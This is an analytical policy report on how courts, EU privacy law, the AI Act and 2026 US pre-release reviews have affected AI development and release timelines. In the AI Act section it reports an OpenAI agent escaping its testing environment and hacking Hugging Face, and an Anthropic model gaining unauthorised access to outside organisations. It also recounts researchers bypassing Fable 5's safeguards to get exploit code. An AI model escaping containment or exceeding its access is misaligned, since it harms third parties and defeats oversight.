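Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that courts have moved too slowly to restrain AI and that the delay favours developers. The central questions were obvious by late 2022. Since then the parties have fought over which court should hear a case, which cases to combine and what evidence to hand over. The Times suit had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 but no decision on fair use. Meanwhile, businesses adopted the models and investors spent enormous sums. A judge with room to decide either way will hesitate to hold that the industry's basic method is illegal when so much depends on it. Wilf-Townsend expects the Supreme Court to avoid such cases for as long as it can.

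The rulings so far broadly fit this account. Alsup found against Anthropic on piracy, where he could impose liability without threatening the industry, and let training stand. The only appeal court to reject a fair use defence did so in a case against a company that had closed five years earlier. But neither example is strong evidence. Copying a direct competitor's summaries was a weak case for fair use anyway, and judges who see training as transformative may simply be right about the law. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a developing consensus among judges that training is transformative, but sharp disagreement on other points.

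Lawsuits are also slow partly because judges let them be. Wilf-Townsend notes that judges have ways to speed cases up, and Bartz went from filing to settlement in about a year because Alsup pushed it along. Anthropic was under pressure because it faced a class of owners, a minimum sum for each work, and a trial date a few months away. If other judges combined those conditions, lawsuits would cost developers much more. But in Bartz they led to a payment, which developers can make without slowing down.

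Legal uncertainty can also hold AI back. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of companies that avoid using AI in health care because they can't tell what they would be liable for. This slows adoption but not development.

### What could change the answer

An injunction against a model in use would slow a developer far more than damages would. If a court barred OpenAI from offering any model trained on the publishers' articles, the company would have to remove the articles from its data, train a new model and repeat its testing. That might take about half a year if OpenAI had prepared nothing, but it has had since 2023 to prepare. A developer that expects to lose can train its next model on a cleaned dataset and have it ready when the order comes. American judges are also reluctant to shut down a widely used product over a small part of its contents when money would compensate the owners.

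The bigger threat to developers is a final appeal ruling that training a general-purpose model is not fair use. Every owner of a registered work could then claim at least $750 for it, and owners could sue together as a class. Wilf-Townsend doubts that training on huge collections of text would remain feasible. Such a ruling probably won't come soon. The appeal in Ross took about 19 months from the trial judge's decision. If Stein rules in early 2027 and an appeal takes as long, the appeals court would rule in the autumn of 2028, almost five years after the Times sued. Congress could also change the law, and the government has already taken the developers' side.

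The ruling might not reach Chinese developers, in which case it could set the frontier back by no more than their lag behind the American leaders. If American courts decided, as a Munich court did, that models contain copies, copyright owners could also try to block sales of foreign models in the United States. That would protect the American market but wouldn't stop anyone training elsewhere.

Developers can also reduce the cost of these suits, most simply by buying the books they train on. At an assumed $20 each, seven million books would have cost Anthropic about $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. But buying books only avoids claims over pirated copies. If training itself requires permission, the developer also needs a licence.

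Licences are already common. News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that press reports valued at more than $250 million over five years, and Axios also has a deal with OpenAI. The Times has sued three AI companies and licenses its work to a fourth. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence, with the same amount going to the publisher. At that combined price of $5,000 a title, licensing seven million books would cost $35 billion, more than even a leading developer would want to pay. Licensing only the 100,000 most useful would cost $500 million, which the largest developers could afford but most of their smaller rivals could not. Each deal also gives publishers better evidence that a market for training licences exists, which weakens developers' fair use defence on the market-harm factor.

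Synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, can partly replace copyrighted text. Microsoft trained its small Phi-4 model largely on such data in 2024. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, which need little copyrighted prose. But the model that generates synthetic data learned from copyrighted works itself, and no court has settled whether that makes it unlawful to train on the output. If it doesn't, a developer could use an existing model to write much of the training data for its successor, and a ruling against training on copyrighted text would most hurt companies that don't yet have a good model.

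## European Union: data protection and the AI Act

European regulators can interrupt an AI service without winning a lawsuit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since May 2018, lets an authority order a company to stop using people's data during an investigation. Italy's authority did this to OpenAI in 2023, within two weeks of a data leak. The EU has since added the AI Act, a law written for AI, which imposes more duties but has taken much longer to come into force.

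### How privacy law reaches training

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. The public web is full of such information, from news stories to forum posts, so developers need a legal basis for training on web data. They can't ask everyone for consent, so most rely on "legitimate interests". A company can use this basis if it needs the data for a genuine purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

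People whose data a company uses on this basis have a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right is much more useful before training starts, because a developer can easily drop someone's posts from the training data but can hardly remove them from a finished model.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority limit or ban the use of data, temporarily or permanently. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, but that if the training was unlawful, an authority could order the company to erase the dataset or even the model. No European authority has publicly ordered such an erasure for a frontier model.

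The GDPR applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, so developers cannot avoid it by training abroad, although doing so did avoid British copyright law in Getty Images v. Stability AI. If a developer has no European base, however, authorities can do little in practice except block its service locally.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023) attribute the urgent investigation to heavy press coverage of ChatGPT and a recent leak of users' conversations. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so the Garante did not have to wait for another country's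 regulator to take the lead.

The order restricted the use of data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users in response. According to The Decoder (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the government. In April the Garante set out its demands, with a deadline of 30 April (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). OpenAI published a notice explaining how it trained on personal data, gave Europeans a way to object, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

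The order did not delay any model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier and did not have to delete or retrain anything. The Garante kept investigating and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal.

Monash University economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block on ChatGPT in Italy to measure how much programmers depended on it. In the first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared about 8,000 users of the code-sharing website GitHub in Italy and nearby countries. The chance that an Italian user published a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only about 2.4 per cent of them published a release on a normal day. Other measures of their activity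 showed no clear change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first version and reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it began. Italians' overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced Italian users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced ones resolved slightly fewer reported problems. The economists suggest that ChatGPT may have distracted beginners or slowed them down with faulty code.

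*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the block immediately reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7 per cent. The three estimates differ in direction, so the block probably had a small effect on programmers.

Users could also get around the block easily. In the 2023 version, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were an estimated 52 percentage points higher on the first working day than they would have been without the block, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not observe VPN use itself, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. A block that lasted a year or covered every AI tool could have had a much larger effect.

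### Meta's pause on training with Europeans' posts

Meta's case involved a longer delay and dealt directly with training. In mid-2024 the company told Europeans that it would train its models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, asked Meta to wait. The company paused the plan on 14 June.

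In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts and on people's conversations with the AI. Users had until 26 May to object. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, and on 23 May the court refused. It accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for the training, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. Training began on 27 May, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm.

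The ruling does not settle the law. The court assessed the facts only quickly and had no time to refer questions to the EU's highest court, as PwC Legal points out. It also let Meta use sensitive information that people had posted about themselves. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

Meta paused training on Europeans' posts for more than 11 months, but it kept training models on other data and releasing them. It published Llama 3.1, its largest model at the time, in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The pause therefore did not delay either release.

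Only Meta's European product was delayed. In June 2024 Meta said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe because, without local data, it could offer only a "second-rate experience". It launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it began training on EU users' posts, and said it had not trained the underlying models on EU users' data. Meta may have overstated its need for the posts to put pressure on the regulators.

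### Investment and new apps after 2018

Researchers have much better data on the GDPR's effect on small technology companies than on large AI developers. In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. They found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40 per cent.

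This method overstates the worldwide loss if investors moved their money instead of withholding it. If each region would have had 100 deals and five moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 95 and America 105, a gap of nearly 10 per cent with no change in the total. The working paper also covers only the first few months, when many companies were still unsure what the law required.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. It estimated that in the long run the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

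The fall in new apps is more worrying than the departures, since many of the apps that left probably had few users. The main weakness of the estimates is that the GDPR applied to any app offered to Europeans, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The estimates rely on timing, and other changes in the store around the same time could have contributed.

Neither study includes companies on the scale of today's frontier developers. Both are consistent with the experience with genetically modified crops, where small developers struggled most with the fixed cost of compliance. A European start-up that was never funded could have become a frontier developer, but the leading developers were already based outside Europe.

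### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks such as loss of human control, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

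| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
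| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Act is not a licensing system, because developers don't have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. If they did, there would probably be a queue like the one for American drone operators, since the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

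The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

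Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and it excludes research and testing before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. A model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it may therefore fall outside the Act. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, urged companies to release new models only after they had passed safety tests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

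Nobody has documented a developer delaying the training of a frontier model because of the Act. Most of the duties involve documents and tests that staff can prepare during training, so they add little to development time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere five days after the first duties for models began. But enforcement started only in August 2026, so developers have not yet had to respond to a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A strict ruling on what counts as adequate testing could still delay releases, and a developer might respond by training for longer or withholding a model from Europe.

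### Products that reached Europe late

Developers have often released a product elsewhere first. The clearest cases come from the years before the Act's duties for models began.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish regulator wanted more information about privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No detailed reason |
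| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules for large digital platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason |

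In every case people elsewhere were already using the model, so the delays affected release in only one market. The reasons for the delays are less certain than the dates. Apple and Meta were in dispute with the EU and stood to benefit if voters blamed regulation for a missing product. Other companies may have been short of computing capacity or still translating their products.

Releasing a model late in Europe probably costs its developer little of the revenue that pays for the next one. If Europe provides a fifth of a model's revenue and the model sells evenly for a year before a better one replaces it, a three-month delay there would cost 5 per cent of the model's revenue, or less if some customers bought it later.

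### The postponement of 2025 and 2026

The EU delayed part of the AI Act before that part applied. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing.

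The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for AI built into products by a year. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether companies had the technical guidance they needed, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

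The official reason, given in the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards were late and national governments were slow to prepare. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Without standards, companies could not be sure how to comply.

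Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Missing standards don't fully explain this, because general-purpose models had none either. The Commission had not requested any for those models by October 2026. It relied instead on a voluntary code of practice that it had published in 2025, and it could have written similar interim guidance for high-risk systems. The difference may be partly political, since the high-risk duties would have fallen on many European businesses, while the duties for the most capable models fall on a handful of developers, most of them American or Chinese.

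Politicians also made the competitive argument openly. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the change through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". She said it had to become simpler to build technology companies in Europe and keep them there. But Parliament's support fell from 569 votes in March 2026 to 423 in June, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). The same law added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

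The European postponement shows that regulation, which kept tightening for American nuclear power, can loosen when a rule hasn't yet taken effect and companies can say that foreign rivals don't face it. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties but left most of them in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that Brussels only gained time. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement before December 2027.

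## US government review of new models before release

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but in June 2026 its government kept two of the world's most capable models from most of their intended users. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for about 18 days after a government order, and OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days at officials' request.

### The order of 2 June

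In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the White House began work on an executive order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. An early draft would have required companies to submit models 90 days before public release. Best AI Tools, a website about AI products, says that the investor David Sacks and Elon Musk reportedly warned of a "chilling effect", and the period was shortened to 30 days. Administration officials disagreed about how strict and how compulsory to make the programme, which delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

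President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult several other officials but does not need anyone's agreement.

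The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as ending at public release. If a developer used the full period and then gave its partners two weeks with the model before release, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

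Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It creates no new power to license models, but it leaves officials free to use powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. The White House treats the section as a ban on licensing, which goes further than its wording.

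Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major models for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define "covered" too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the problems.

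### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive was an export control, which normally restricts foreign access to sensitive goods and know-how. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

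The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company also said that the government had taken part in weeks of testing before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect it from an order three days after release.

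Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the attack code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the result is right, attackers could get almost everything the order denied them elsewhere, while everyone else lost a useful product.

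To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use.

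The ban on foreign employees affected research as well as the release. American developers employ many researchers from abroad, and for 18 days those at Anthropic could not lawfully use the company's best model in their research. Anthropic did not estimate the lost work in either statement. The loss was probably small, because staff could use older models and American colleagues could continue their work. If the directive had lasted six months, it would have slowed research in a way that an ordinary release rule does not.

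### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day. Customers first needed government clearance, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The law firm Steptoe says about 20 organisations were approved and notes that the list is not public.

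OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company accepted the process as the quickest way to a wider release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI got what a source called a green light on 7 July and released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

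By OpenAI's account of its plans, the government's request delayed the company by 13 days. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks, though he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). OpenAI had also given a safety reason for releasing the model in phases, which was that its tests could not cover every way people might misuse it. It might therefore have chosen a shorter preview even without the government's request.

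### The framework of August

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the government did not publish it. Companies that were not invited remained "in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers sharing models with other governments.

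*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, relying on unnamed sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Several officials from different parts of the government run the review, rather than a single agency.

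Officials reportedly want to see a model as close as possible to launch. That leaves little testing for the review to overlap with, so 30 days of review could add close to 30 days to the schedule.

Developers must also keep the model in a secure environment during the review, with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's staff could not freely use the model until the review ended. If so, the review would slow in-house research as well as release. But the phrase could also mean only that few people may access the copy under review, and developers would have little reason to volunteer for a review that kept their staff from using the model freely.

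Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. One possible reason is that the developers that worry Washington most, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese and would be unlikely to hand their models to the NSA. But a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did, while nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. That would be a reason to review open-weight models more carefully before release.

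Leaving open-weight models out of the reviews matters little when reviews last two or three weeks, because the best closed models are several months ahead. If reviews grew to three months or more, companies that release open weights could overtake those whose models are reviewed. According to Nolan, some smaller American developers worry instead that customers will prefer closed models because they look "government-approved".

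### Releases from September to December

Later releases went more smoothly, at least in public. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, with changes to address complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fable 5.1 was generally available immediately. Mythos 5.1 went only to some American organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access, according to the technology site tbreak.

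OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cyber capability, which it defines as the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The government reviewed Astra before release. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had not asked for any changes (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

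Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long the Astra review took. If it began once the framework was ready on 4 August, it lasted no more than 30 days. It may not have delayed the release, because OpenAI had itself slowed the model in August over its cyber abilities, and Altman said the launch took longer than he had hoped.

OpenAI also tightened its internal rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it in-house. The federal framework does not appear to require such a test.

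Anthropic itself imposed the longest known delay. On 30 November it postponed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January if progress on safety and security was not good enough. He may have been partly influenced by the government's action on Fable 5, because having to recall that model gave Anthropic good reason to be careful with the next one.

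| Model | What happened | Known delay | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On sale 9 June, off 12 June, back 1 July | 18 days | Commerce Department's order |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview 26 June, public 9 July | 13 days | White House request |
| Fable 5.1 | General release in early September | None reported | |
| GPT-6 Astra | First customers 3 September, paid users soon after | Not disclosed | At least partly OpenAI |
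| Anthropic's newest model | Postponed on 30 November | Six weeks or more | Anthropic |

There may have been other cases that the public didn't hear about. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December by the journalist Jim VandeHei (2026), reports on private dealings between the government and developers and compares them to "a secret regulatory regime". The LessWrong user interstice (2026), who reposted the text, highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the table is incomplete and the review is less voluntary than officials say.

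According to the same article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

### What was slowed, and what it cost

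The encryption request is the only reported case in which the US government asked developers to hold back research itself, and it covered one subject rather than training in general. Nothing suggests that the Fable 5 order or the GPT-5.6 request delayed a training run. OpenAI released Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 became public, and Anthropic updated Fable 5 within two months of restoring it.

Dean Ball, who once worked in the Trump administration, says each week of delay comes out of a model's most profitable period. If he is right, a late release can still slow development indirectly by reducing the revenue that funds it.

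The 2026 dates allow a rough estimate of this effect. If a model would have been a developer's best product for $L$ days and a delay takes away $d$ of them, the share lost is $d/L$. Fable 5 would have been Anthropic's best public model for about 84 days, from 9 June to the start of September, so the 18 days it lost were 21 per cent of that period. OpenAI planned to sell GPT-5.6 widely from 26 June and replaced it 69 days after that date, so the 13 days it lost were 19 per cent.

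On this measure Ball has a good case, since losing a fifth of a product's best period is serious for a company that has spent billions on training and chips. The loss grows as releases speed up. A full 30-day delay would use up a third of a 90-day best period and half of a 60-day one. Developers might then submit only every second or third model and keep the rest for their own use.

But the companies probably lost much less than a fifth of their revenue. Customers could keep paying for older models, and Anthropic could use the idle chips to serve them. GPT-5.6 was also not on general sale at any point while Fable 5 was unavailable, so neither company could take full advantage of the other's delay. When a review delays all the leading models equally, their profitable period mostly starts and ends later rather than getting shorter, unless open-weight rivals catch up in the meantime.

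The delays of two or three weeks do not seem to have deterred investors either, or threatened funding for the next round of data centres. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that Axios said could break records.

### Whether this is already licensing

In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a post written in June, Ball said that the executive order had set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with both of them, reached the same conclusion because OpenAI accepted "voluntary" limits two weeks after the government had forced a rival's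 models off the market.

The Next Web disagrees, at least for Astra, arguing that the government could not have withheld approval because it had no power to grant it. That is legally correct under the order, but in practice OpenAI knew that the Commerce Department could act against a model within hours. No developer has openly refused a request, which makes the disagreement harder to settle.

Critics also worry about favouritism. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over whether to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress accepts that the Fable 5 order may have been legitimate, but argues that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model and allow a competitor's. Ball could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish",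 according to Steptoe.

### Why export law fits badly

The Commerce Department used export controls because it already had them and could apply them in an afternoon. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. For several reasons, these controls seem to be the wrong tool for judging whether a model is safe to release.

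Export law treats people differently by nationality, but a hacker's nationality has little to do with the danger they pose. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a hospital security team in France. In practice it applied to Americans too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

Export law also deals mainly with things that a company transfers to others, such as a machine, a blueprint or a program. Fable 5's customers sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, but never received the model. Lawyers can argue that an answer contains controlled know-how, but that argument stretches rules that officials wrote for shipments and technical documents.

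US export rules generally do not cover published software and technology, so a company that posts its model weights online may escape controls that apply to a company that keeps its weights private. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

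Finally, export law gives companies few ways to object. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public consultation and court review. Anthropic said the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. A government needs this speed and secrecy to stop a weapons shipment, but they are poorly suited to deciding every few weeks whether hundreds of millions of people may use a product.

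### What compulsory approval would need

A president can ask developers to submit their models, but the government needs authority from Congress to compel them or to punish those who refuse. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If an agency tried to base an AI licensing system on an old statute about commerce or computer security, developers would have a strong case against it.

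A statute would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", where somebody needs official permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that under such a system the official must decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to enforce a refusal, and the court must rule promptly.

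Whether this applies to AI depends on whether a model's weights count as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel had reasoned that programmers read code to exchange ideas. That argument is weaker for weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers in the same way.

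On the other hand, a chatbot produces text, and blocking a model because of what it might write would look more like censorship than blocking it because it can break into computers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. This seems sensible because developers have also asked for most of these protections, such as published standards, a deadline and quick access to a judge.

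The August framework has a 30-day limit but, as far as outsiders know, no public standards and no appeal. If Congress made it compulsory without changing it, it would be easy to challenge in court. Developers could even challenge it while it is voluntary, because the Supreme Court ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to suppress speech indirectly. No developer has brought such a case, probably because the delays have been short and developers value a good relationship with the government more than two weeks of sales.

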